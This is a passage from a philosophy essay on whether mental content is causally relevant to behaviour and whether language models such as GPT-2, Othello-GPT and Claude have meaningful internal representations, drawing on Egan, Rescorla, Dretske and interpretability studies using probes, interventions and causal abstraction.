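Dropping the requirement, as Largo does, has the advantage that we don't have to change our minds about the intelligence of any person or animal, and we can keep the definitions that psychologists use. The case for the requirement also rested on examples such as Block's lookup table, which has several defects besides a lack of meaning.

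Common sense supports the defender's choice, but less than it seems to. Baysan quotes Jerry Fodor's remark that if his wanting isn't causally responsible for his reaching, nor his believing for his saying, then "it's the end of the world". Most of us are more confident that our thoughts affect what we do than of any premise about sufficient physical causes. But an epiphenomenalist about content can agree that Fodor's wanting causes his reaching, because the wanting is a brain state with physical effects. The patient who kicked her doctor would have kicked the nurse if she had blamed the nurse, but that different belief would have involved a different brain state, which might account for the different kick. We can't tell from common sense whether the content or the vehicle made the difference, so both sides need a theory of what it would take for content to matter.

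### Egan's account of content as a gloss

Largo takes much of his case from the philosopher Frances Egan, who is a realist about vehicles but not about content. She thinks that the brain really contains the structures neuroscientists call representations, and that they cause behaviour, but that scientists assign contents to them to suit the purposes of an explanation.

Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, discusses a model of how people reach for objects. The brain computes the position of the hand, *h*, and the position of the target, *t*, then subtracts one from the other to get the movement it needs, *d*:

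*d* = *t* − *h*.

Suppose a cup is 40 centimetres to the right of some fixed point and 30 in front of it, while the hand is 10 to the right and 20 in front. Then *d* = (40, 30) − (10, 20) = (30, 10), so the hand must travel 30 centimetres to the right and 10 forward. Further computations turn this into changes in joint angles.

The same subtraction could be about things other than hands and cups. Egan observes that a mariner who knew the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port could use it to plot his course. She also says that a mechanism in the visual system that smooths out patterns of light would compute the same mathematical function if it were part of the auditory system.

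In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan calls the scientific core of such an explanation the "theory proper". It specifies the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and the structures involved. Its ecological component states what those structures regularly correlate with in a normal environment. In the reaching model, one structure varies with the position of the cup. Egan holds that these facts fully explain why people usually grasp the cup and why they sometimes miss. Saying that the structure represents the cup adds an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the computations with the ability we wanted to understand.

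In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan writes that the gloss lets scientists classify what a mechanism does as accurate or mistaken. It can also stand in for a mechanism they haven't yet worked out. But scientists can't assign any content they like. To interpret a brain state as representing share prices, for example, they would need evidence that it tracked the market.

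Egan's account could also settle the dispute about what a toad or frog represents when it sees its prey. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that the state means "fly", while one who studies its eyes may prefer "small dark moving thing". Both can be right, because they are explaining different things. But if states are accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss, they have no original meaning, so Egan's account threatens the representational view's first condition as well as its second.

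In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir objects that scientists may need content to say which function a system computes. He describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. If "high" stands for "true", this is an OR gate. If "low" stands for "true", the same device is an AND gate, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir imagines connecting it to a robot arm in two ways. In one, high voltages indicate pressure on the sensors, and OR explains why the arm moves when anything presses on either sensor. In the other, low voltages indicate pressure, and AND explains why the arm moves only when something presses on both. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If he is right and content is a gloss, the computation is partly a gloss too.

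In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the differences between the two cases are causal. We can explain the arm's movements from the voltages the gate receives and how it responds, without asking what anything represents. This seems right about the arm, but we could then leave out the words "AND" and "OR" too, which suggests that the mathematical description is also a gloss. A review of Egan's book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science similarly questions whether such "mathematical content" deserves the name. The review adds that realists will ask why the mathematical description fits the system so well, and will answer that the system really computes with states that have content. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) go further in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, arguing that because one physical state can realise several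 formal descriptions, content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it.

Another objection, which Mace and Roskies make in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, is that content is essential for identifying vehicles, the causal structures that Egan considers real. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with whatever they suspect the brain is representing, such as a feature of an image. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that they must look for such a correlation. But a correlation isn't yet a meaning, and an idea that guides a search needn't be part of the final explanation.

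Egan's examples come mostly from early vision and the control of movement, which may be where content matters least. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, argues that many self-contained processes, including early perception, can be explained without content. But he thinks content is indispensable for explaining processes that are open to revision based on almost anything a person knows. For example, a light in her neighbour's window, a remark in a shop or an unpaid bill might each lead someone to stop believing that he is away. These clues look and sound nothing alike, and it is hard to say why they all affect the same belief without mentioning what they are about. If Knoll is right, the second condition could fail for the mechanism that guides a hand to a cup and still hold for the kinds of thinking usually called intelligent.

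### Changing a robot's map

Egan asks whether scientists can leave content out of an explanation. The philosopher Michael Rescorla asks what would happen if the content were different. He relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, which treats a cause as something you could in principle use to change its effect. In a simplified form:

*X* causes *Y* if and only if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed *X* and no other variable would change *Y*.

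A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one on, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla uses an interventionist view of causation to argue that content is causally relevant to computation. On this view, content is causally relevant to behaviour if a suitable change in content would change the behaviour, even if content doesn't act directly on a nerve or a switch. Rescorla rejects the usual picture of digital computers, on which computation is sensitive to the form of symbols but not their meaning. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he calls this idea an "ungrounded philosophical dogma".

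A delivery robot shows how hard this test is to apply. The robot has explored a corridor and stored the distance from its charging dock to each room. The entry for the kitchen is 01100, which is 12 in binary. When someone sends the robot to the kitchen, it drives 12 metres and stops at the right door. If an engineer changes the entry to 10100, which is 20, the robot drives 20 metres and stops outside a cupboard.

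The map used to show the kitchen 12 metres away, and now it shows it 20 metres away. The robot's behaviour changed along with the content, which suggests that the content was causally relevant. But the engineer also changed two binary digits, and the robot's motors respond to those digits. Woodward's condition requires an intervention that changes nothing except the supposed cause. A critic can say that the engineer changed the vehicle, meaning the digits that carry the content, and that the change in content had no effect of its own.

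We could try to change the content without changing the digits. Imagine an identical robot that explored a different building, where the kitchen is also 12 metres from the dock. Its entry is also 01100, but is about a different kitchen. Both robots still drive 12 metres. This is Putnam's example again, and it supports the critic. The robots do arrive at different kitchens, but only because they started in different buildings.

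Now suppose the engineer makes the first robot store its numbers backwards, so that 12 becomes 00110, and adjusts the motor controller to match. The entry still means 12 metres and the robot still drives 12 metres, so its behaviour seems to depend on the entry's content and not on the particular digits. Without the adjustment to the controller, the robot would have stopped after 6 metres. The critic will reply that the engineer had to change the controller as well, and that "12 metres" is just a convenient label for whatever entry makes the wheels turn that far.

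Interventionists can also object that the critic's standard is too strict. Nobody can change the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of its molecules, yet raising the temperature can burst a balloon. By analogy, it might be unreasonable to demand a change in content that leaves the vehicle untouched. This reply has some merit, but the analogy is imperfect. The motion of the molecules fixes the temperature, whereas the digits in the robot's memory don't fix which kitchen they are about, so two robots could have the same digits and different contents.

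The two sides agree about where each of these robots will stop, but disagree about which differences count as differences in content and whether a fair test has to hold the vehicle fixed. The same issue arises when researchers intervene on artificial neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use these networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* to discuss when a system computes over representations.

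### Accuracy as a cause of success

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) avoid part of this problem by explaining a system's success instead of its movements. They propose that the cause of success is how closely the structure of a representation matches that of its target. The robot's map has such a structure because it shows the order of the rooms and the distances between them. The table shows what happens when we change the map's kitchen entry, the kitchen's position, or both.

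| Kitchen entry | Real position of kitchen | Robot stops at | Finds the kitchen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 12 m | 12 m | Yes |
| 20 m | 12 m | 20 m | No |
| 12 m | 20 m | 12 m | No |
| 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | Yes |

The entry alone is enough to predict where the robot will stop, but not whether it will find the kitchen. An entry of 20 leads to failure in one building and success in another. If we know whether the entry matches the real position, we can predict the outcome in all four cases. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the match itself is causally relevant to success, even though the only way to change it is to change the map or the world.

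They illustrate the idea with rats. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation, tend to fire together in patterns that correspond to the layout of a maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment that distorts these patterns by different amounts in a rat that has learned a maze. If the rat relies on the match between the patterns and the maze, its ability to find food should decline in proportion to the distortion. They accept that a closer match helps only up to a point, because a map that copied every detail would take too many resources to store and use.

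They also think this distinguishes maps from simple detectors. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the temperature changes, so its shapes are ordered like the temperatures. But the thermostat would still work if someone scrambled that order, as long as each shape switched the boiler on or off at the right temperature. If someone scrambled the distances in the robot's map, the robot would get lost.

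O'Brien also uses resemblance to explain why content matters. *Rethinking intelligence* relies instead on the philosopher Nirshberg, who argued in 2023 that structural representations face the same objections as their rivals. One objection is that the vehicle alone causes the behaviour. Another is that if a state has its content partly because of how the system uses it, the content can't explain that use without circularity. A map of Chicago helps a visitor only if she uses it to get around Chicago, so its resemblance to the city isn't enough to explain her success. The test that favours the map would also favour a detector, because a toad's snaps would fail too if we broke the connection between the firing of its prey-detecting cells and the presence of prey.

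This comparison makes structural representations look less special, but it doesn't show that either kind of content has no causal effect. One could equally conclude that the success of both the toad and the robot depends on how their internal states relate to the world.

A more serious difficulty is that the match differs from the content. In two rows of the table, the robot's map puts the kitchen 12 metres away, but the map is accurate in only one of them. The robot's success depends on this accuracy, which involves both the map's content and the kitchen's actual position. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's argument therefore gives content a role in explaining why the robot finds the kitchen, but not a role of its own in explaining why it drives 12 metres. Egan could also say that the match belongs to the ecological component of the theory, where nobody needs to call it content.

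### Causing and explaining

"Content causes behaviour" is a stronger claim than "content explains behaviour", and Largo's phrase "causal explanations of behavior" could suggest either. Jackson's paper shows how content could explain behaviour without causing it. A golf ball breaks a window because of its weight and speed. We can correctly identify the cause as "the ball Gomez hit", although a ball with the same weight and speed would have broken the window whoever hit it. Jackson thinks that explanations in terms of beliefs work similarly. "She thought it was Earl Grey" identifies a state of her brain by what usually causes it, but the state's physical properties cause her behaviour. We use such descriptions because we know far too little about the brain to replace them.

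Using a meaning to pick out a cause doesn't satisfy the second condition, however. "The note that means love" may correctly identify the soprano's note that broke the glass, but the note's meaning didn't help break it. Egan's gloss isn't enough either. Someone might find it convenient to say that Block's lookup machine answered "Paris" because it remembered the capital of France. If convenience were enough, the machine would meet the second condition whenever someone had a reason to describe it this way, and the condition could no longer distinguish intelligence from imitation.

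Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, defends a more demanding kind of explanation. Building on Dretske, he argues that a state contributes as a mental representation if it belongs to a system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour towards the things it represents, and has this role because of a distinctively cognitive process, such as learning from errors. A state could meet all three conditions even if nobody ever interpreted it, and in this respect Rupert's explanation resembles Dretske's structuring causes.

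The representational view needs an explanation of this intermediate kind. Dretske's original sentence requires that thinking explain doing. The exclusion argument rules out content acting on the muscles alongside the nerve signals, but Dretske's sentence doesn't require that. The explanation does have to depend on the system and its surroundings, though, and not on the interests of the person describing it.

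Largo's second argument looks much weaker once we separate these claims. If he means that content isn't an extra cause of each movement, he may be right, but intelligence on this view doesn't require such a cause. If he means that content plays no part in any objective explanation of behaviour, the exclusion argument doesn't establish this, though it would refute the view's claim about human beings if it were true.

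Egan's position is the harder one to answer, because she can accept every fact about the rat's maze and the robot's corridor and still describe them as correlations and matches. A defender could reply that content consists in relations like these. Egan's theory proper would then include content under another name, just as a chemist who writes "H₂O" hasn't left out water. Egan rejects this mainly because the relations don't settle whether the frog's state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The second condition therefore depends on whether a theory of content can solve that problem, or can show that content can explain what an animal does without being so precise.

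## Checking the two conditions in language models

Grzankowski wants researchers to judge language models by what happens inside them. These systems are ideal for this in one respect, because researchers can record every number a network computes while it processes a sentence, change any of those numbers, and run the sentence again, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of activations for every word or part of a word. These activations are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out whether any of the vectors means anything, and whether its meaning affects the output.

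### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a network's activations. Yetman gives the example of a network that translates between English and French. Researchers record the activations in one layer for many sentences and train the probe to identify each sentence's language from those activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the language.

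Researchers test whether the network uses that information by intervening on its activations. They change the activations partway through the processing, for example so that an English sentence produces the pattern typical of a French one, and see how the output changes. Networks often seem to encode a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations, so the intervention can be as simple as adding a vector to the activations.

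Yetman uses these methods to check four conditions. An internal state *R* of a system *S* represents a feature *z* if:

1. *R* carries information about *z*.
2. *S* is able to exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables *S* to behave robustly in ways related to *z*.
4. *R* plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The information here is mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

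*I*(*z*, *R*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*).

*H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about *z* before we look at *R*, and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences are French, the uncertainty about whether a sentence is French is one bit. Activations that settle this question carry one bit of information about it, and activations unrelated to it carry none. Yetman requires only that *R* carry some information about *z*, whereas Dretske required certainty. "Robustly" means that the behaviour would survive small changes in circumstances.

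Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient for representation and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Information and exploitability bear mainly on the representational view's first condition, while behaviour and causal role bear mainly on its second. But none of Yetman's conditions concerns where a state got its meaning. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the temperature and reliably controls the boiler, so it seems to satisfy all four, even though an engineer gave it its meaning.

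They also don't require that a state be able to misrepresent. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had proposed this requirement, arguing that misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman objects that a driver whose map of Toronto is right only about the highways will do fine if she stays on them. That is a good reason not to equate accuracy with success, but it doesn't show that something could be a map without being able to be wrong.

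A probe can mislead if it is powerful enough to work out the answer from information that the network never puts together, so researchers prefer small probes. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where a child's success in following the clues is better evidence that you could follow them than a clever friend's success. A probe may also pick up the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes had probably learned to detect something other than truth, because they did well only until they had to classify negated versions of the statements, when some did worse than chance.

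Interventions have the opposite weakness. If changing a state has no effect, the network may still have been using it, because another part can compensate for the change. This happened in the first of Grzankowski's two cases.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model from 2019 with about 117 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 percent in its own run.

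The researchers concentrated on attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them. To find out which ones mattered, Wang and colleagues took a head's output for a sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it, along one chosen route, into the processing of the original sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that route was important. They started at the output and worked backwards until they had a circuit of 26 heads, which carries out roughly this procedure:

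1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and where. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group of heads, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this by calculating what the name movers would output for each of many names. The same name was among the top five candidates over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

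To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explained, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with an average. The circuit alone kept 87 percent of the model's usual preference for the right name. But when they disabled all the name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. They also found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit very differently from the full model, so their account is incomplete.

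The circuit implies that the model relies on repetition, so repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day, just before John hands over the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence was about John instead, it did so 0.4 percent of the time. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

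### Why Grzankowski calls the circuit dumb

Grzankowski concludes that the researchers have "found a dumb process". He suggests that a competent speaker might choose "Mary" because John is doing the giving and people don't usually give things to themselves. Removing the repeated name produces the same answer without any information about giving. To him, this looks more like mechanical pattern matching than thought.

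This verdict is puzzling for someone who accepts the two conditions, because the circuit seems to come close to meeting both. Some of its states carry information about which name occurred twice and where it first appeared. Later heads use that information, and when Wang and colleagues altered it, the model's preference changed accordingly. Training, rather than an engineer, connected the heads in this way, presumably because spotting repeated names helped to predict the next word. On Dretske's theory, an indicator acquires original meaning through this kind of process.

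Grzankowski allows that GPT-2 Small may have original meaning, or even intelligence, in identifying word occurrences, though he does not pursue the idea. So the circuit may have meaningful states that help produce its output. But it lacks states about giving and receiving, much as Clever Hans lacked states about numbers.

Grzankowski therefore seems to rely on a further requirement, that the contents driving the behaviour suit the task. That requirement is reasonable if the question is whether GPT-2 Small understands indirect objects, but it doesn't follow that the process is entirely unintelligent. If meeting the two conditions is enough for a spark of intelligence, as he later says about Othello, then the name circuit may have a very small one.

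Applying the further requirement also means deciding which contents suit a task. Grzankowski leaves this to linguistics and accepts that there may be several competent ways to finish the sentence. The model's mistakes are some help here. The remark that Mary had a good day makes no difference to who is receiving the milk, so a process that switches to "John" because of it is responding to irrelevant information.

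### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, you have to know where each player's discs are. A list of past moves doesn't directly show this, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

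Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each playable square was represented as one of 60 "words", and the network was never given a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate on a normal set of games was still just 0.02 percent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

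They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The lowest error rate for linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, was 20.4 percent in any layer, not much better than the 26.7 percent they achieved on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reached an error rate of 1.7 percent. Their lowest on an untrained network was 25.4 percent, so training had made the board readable.

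For the intervention, the researchers adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output was a different board, for example one with a single disc changed from black to white. They counted as errors the illegal moves that the network then predicted and the legal moves it missed, judging both by the altered board. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In 1,000 positions that can't arise in a legal game, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the training data can't have included any game that led to such a board.

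Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the color of each disc, which was the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" classified at most 75 percent of squares correctly, while one for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figure. This coding makes sense, since the rules are the same for both players. It also made interventions easier, because Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc by adding a vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

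Grzankowski connects this discovery with the old dispute about what a toad represents when it snaps at prey. He suggests that careful experiments can narrow down the content of a state. In ordinary games, "black" and "mine" describe the same disc on one move and different discs on the next, so researchers could tell which of them the network tracked. That is progress, but "fly" and "food" would be harder to separate in a toad's natural surroundings.

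Othello networks also show that a network can contain information without using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that networks with few layers do not use the board representation causally, whereas deeper ones use it in their middle layers. Even the deeper network seems to combine more than one method. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, and increasingly often after that, the correct set of legal moves appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. The network may be using a shortcut, since each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Yet when they changed the board representation late in the game, the predictions still changed to match.

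Grzankowski concludes that if the board representation affects the predictions because of what it represents, this is a real spark of intelligence. The interventions support the claim that it affects the predictions. They don't show why training gave it this role, which is what matters in Dretske's theory. Training plausibly preserved the representation because it matched the board, since information about the board is so useful for predicting legal moves, but neither team tested this by breaking the match during training.

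This also helps explain why he treats the two networks differently. Both have states that carry information and affect what comes next, but in the Othello network that information is about what makes a move legal.

### Larger models and an unexpected failure

Othello-GPT is tiny and only predicts Othello moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained the models to predict Othello moves and found that all seven had also learned the layout of the board, and that their board features were very similar.

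For evidence from ordinary language, Yetman describes a 2024 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed this pattern at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it didn't belong and described itself as the bridge.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to what Grzankowski found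 missing in GPT-2 Small, because the intermediate step is about the right thing. But they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the one through Texas, and said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Other research gives reason for caution. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the physics behind them. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

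A physicist who knows Newton's laws can use them for new problems. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network some extra training on a different task, predicting the force on each planet. According to Newton,

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had already organised its predictions around masses and distances should have picked this up quickly. Instead its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, one sample of solar systems gave

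*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),

which is nonsense as physics and doesn't mention distance. Four other samples gave four different formulas. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

So very accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent model of what lies behind the data. But the result doesn't show that the network represents nothing, because Vafa and colleagues studied how it behaved after more training and didn't look inside it. The astronomer Kepler could think about planets and use the shapes of their orbits to predict their motion without knowing about gravity. A network might likewise have states that represent positions and paths but none that represent forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, says that the reason for the failure remained unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different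 kind of network recovered the law of gravity after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

They found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to output the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves. This is more compatible with the earlier results than it may seem, because even a probe that classifies 99.6 percent of squares correctly makes, on average, one mistake every four boards. But it raises the question of whether a state that seems to mean "this disc is mine" might mean something closer to "these moves are available".

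### About the world or about text

Othello-GPT never had contact with a board, so Grzankowski wonders how any of its states could indicate one. He suggests that they may represent something abstract, the Othello position. That works for a game, because a list of moves fully determines the position. It's less clear how to explain representations of cats in a model that was trained on a lot of text about them but never had contact with one.

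Text preserves some of the structure of the world. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they paired codes and names at random. To check that the model wasn't just recalling memorised pairs, they also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code went with a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 percent on this version.

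The model had evidently learned something about how colours are related, but the structure it learned matches the relations between colour words as well as those between colours. Iwan Williams (2025) takes up this problem in *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?* He argues that a model's states aren't about the world just because they match it. The model also has to exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. But a text-only model's tasks seem to involve only text. If success means predicting the next word, the match with relations between words may explain it just as well as the match with the world.

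Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so. A language model's states can carry information about cats because people who wrote about cats were often responding to real cats. They think training on human feedback, in particular, can provide the right kind of history. If people reward a model for saying true things about cats, the standard for its answers is no longer just what usually comes next in a text.

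Grzankowski also thinks this kind of feedback is the most promising option, but he sees a difficulty. The person giving the feedback means to talk about cats, and it isn't obvious how that intention gets passed on to the model. One could add that people reward answers that seem true to them, whether or not they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that selection is often indirect. For example, evolution favoured the toad's nerve cells for their connection with food, although the toad's eyes can't detect nourishment.

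Yetman takes no side in this dispute and accepts that a model can represent features of text. The representational view, taken literally, can accept this too. A state that means "this word is a plural noun" can be right or wrong and can help determine the next word. So a model whose states were only about text could still meet both conditions, as the octopus on the telegraph cable might, though it wouldn't be thinking about cats. The dispute mainly matters for the further requirement that Grzankowski applied to GPT-2 Small, because few of the questions people ask a chatbot are about text.

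### Whose interpretation is it?

Researchers choose a probe's labels before they train it. Li and colleagues chose "black" and "white", got usable results from their nonlinear probe, and learned only later that "mine" and "yours" fitted better. The account of content that Largo takes from Egan treats even the better labels as part of the researchers' description of the network. On this account, the network has activations and connections, and people find it helpful to call some of them a board.

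Success with a probe is weak evidence against this, because a researcher with enough data can decode many things that the system itself never uses. The philosopher Rosa Cao, quoted by Yetman, proposes a more demanding test, in which changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". A change in output is not enough to pass, since disrupting a network at random will usually cause one. In the Othello experiments, the network's new predictions were the legal moves for the board that the researchers had put there, even when no legal game could produce that board. If "board" were merely a convenient label, it would be surprising that the label predicted the network's behaviour so precisely in situations that were new to it.

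Egan could still reply that this reveals only a correlation and a mechanism, but the results at least limit which labels researchers may use.

An example from Grzankowski shows why the choice of label can matter. Two models assess mortgage applications, and neither approves any Hispanic applicant. One represents ethnicity and uses it. The other is sensitive to a financially irrelevant property that, by coincidence, all and only the Hispanic applicants share. Grzankowski says the bank should shut both down, but that only the first is implementing racism. A probe for ethnicity would succeed on both models, since the two properties always occur together in the data. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to construct cases where an applicant has only one of the properties and see which one each model responds to.

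### Finding any algorithm in any network

A more technical objection challenges interventions as well as probes. Researchers often use an approach called causal abstraction, which starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses, including some intermediate step. In the task with John and Mary, that step might be to check whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers then look for a mapping between this step and part of the network's activations. To test the mapping, they copy that part of the activations from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another. If the output changes just as it would under the hypothesized algorithm, they conclude that the network implements that algorithm.

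Whether an algorithm maps onto a network depends on which mappings researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, with no limit on how complicated a mapping can be, any algorithm maps perfectly onto any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it. A complicated enough mapping can then identify the exact input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and pick a pattern that produces that answer, with the network contributing almost nothing.

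They also took untrained language models with random connections, which couldn't do the task with the names, and trained flexible mappings between these models and the ABAB–ABBA algorithm. The swaps still produced the right answer 100 percent of the time, so passing a test like that can't be evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard relate this result to an older puzzle. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a naive view of what it takes to run a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Requiring the right causal relations between the object's states doesn't solve the puzzle if the mappings are completely unconstrained, because then "every neural network implements every algorithm". Many philosophers had assumed that this requirement would be enough. Researchers need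 something besides the results of interventions to exclude the silly mappings.

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Linear ones did much better in experiments by Sutter and colleagues. They came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. But Sutter and colleagues couldn't say why this should make linear mappings the right ones, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some features in nonlinear ways. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that linear mappings can link causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. A somewhat more flexible mapping could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

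Another remedy is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a different set for testing, their flexible mappings failed, which suggests that the mappings had memorised particular cases.

The Othello results meet these standards fairly well. Nanda and colleagues used linear directions that worked across games the probe hadn't seen. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues were less constrained, but they failed on an untrained network, where a mere codebook could have succeeded. Still, the theorem exposes a gap in the method, because a defender of the representational view needs a principled reason to prefer one mapping to another. The most natural candidate is that a state means what the later parts of the network use it for, which is much like Millikan's account of the toad.

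### A sceptic and two believers

Philosophers who have reviewed this kind of evidence still disagree. Lisa Titus argues in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024) that a model trained on how often words occur together can produce text that seems meaningful without meaning playing any part in the process. Grzankowski says that he and Titus mostly agree, including on the need for processing that depends on meaning, but that she is more doubtful that language models develop and use suitable representations. Yetman groups her with those who see the models as something like enormous lookup tables.

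Othello-GPT coped with games whose openings it had never seen, so it is hard to defend the claim that every language model is like a lookup table. This result does less to weaken Titus's worry about meaning, because a network can generalise very well by using statistical patterns among words, and she can say that those patterns explain all of its success.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reach a more positive verdict in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models satisfy the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation, and conclude that the models have robust internal representations. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions in language models inconclusive.

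Their strategy doesn't require choosing the correct theory of content first. It works best for the representational view's first condition. Even if the theories agree that a state represents something, that doesn't settle what it represents, which is largely what the disagreement with Titus is about. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein can say that the features Lindsey and colleagues found between Dallas and Austin represent Texas, while Titus can say that they reflect how the word "Texas" is distributed in text. Swapping in the features for California changes the answer to "Sacramento", which fits both readings because the word patterns in almost all of the model's training text match the facts about the places.

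## Whether intelligence needs representations at all

Some philosophers and engineers deny that intelligence requires representations. If they are right, what a language model's features represent does not matter to its intelligence. The most direct way to show that they are right would be to find something intelligent that has no meaningful internal states. A defender of the representational view can answer any such example by denying that the thing is intelligent or by arguing that it has representations.

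### Brooks's robots

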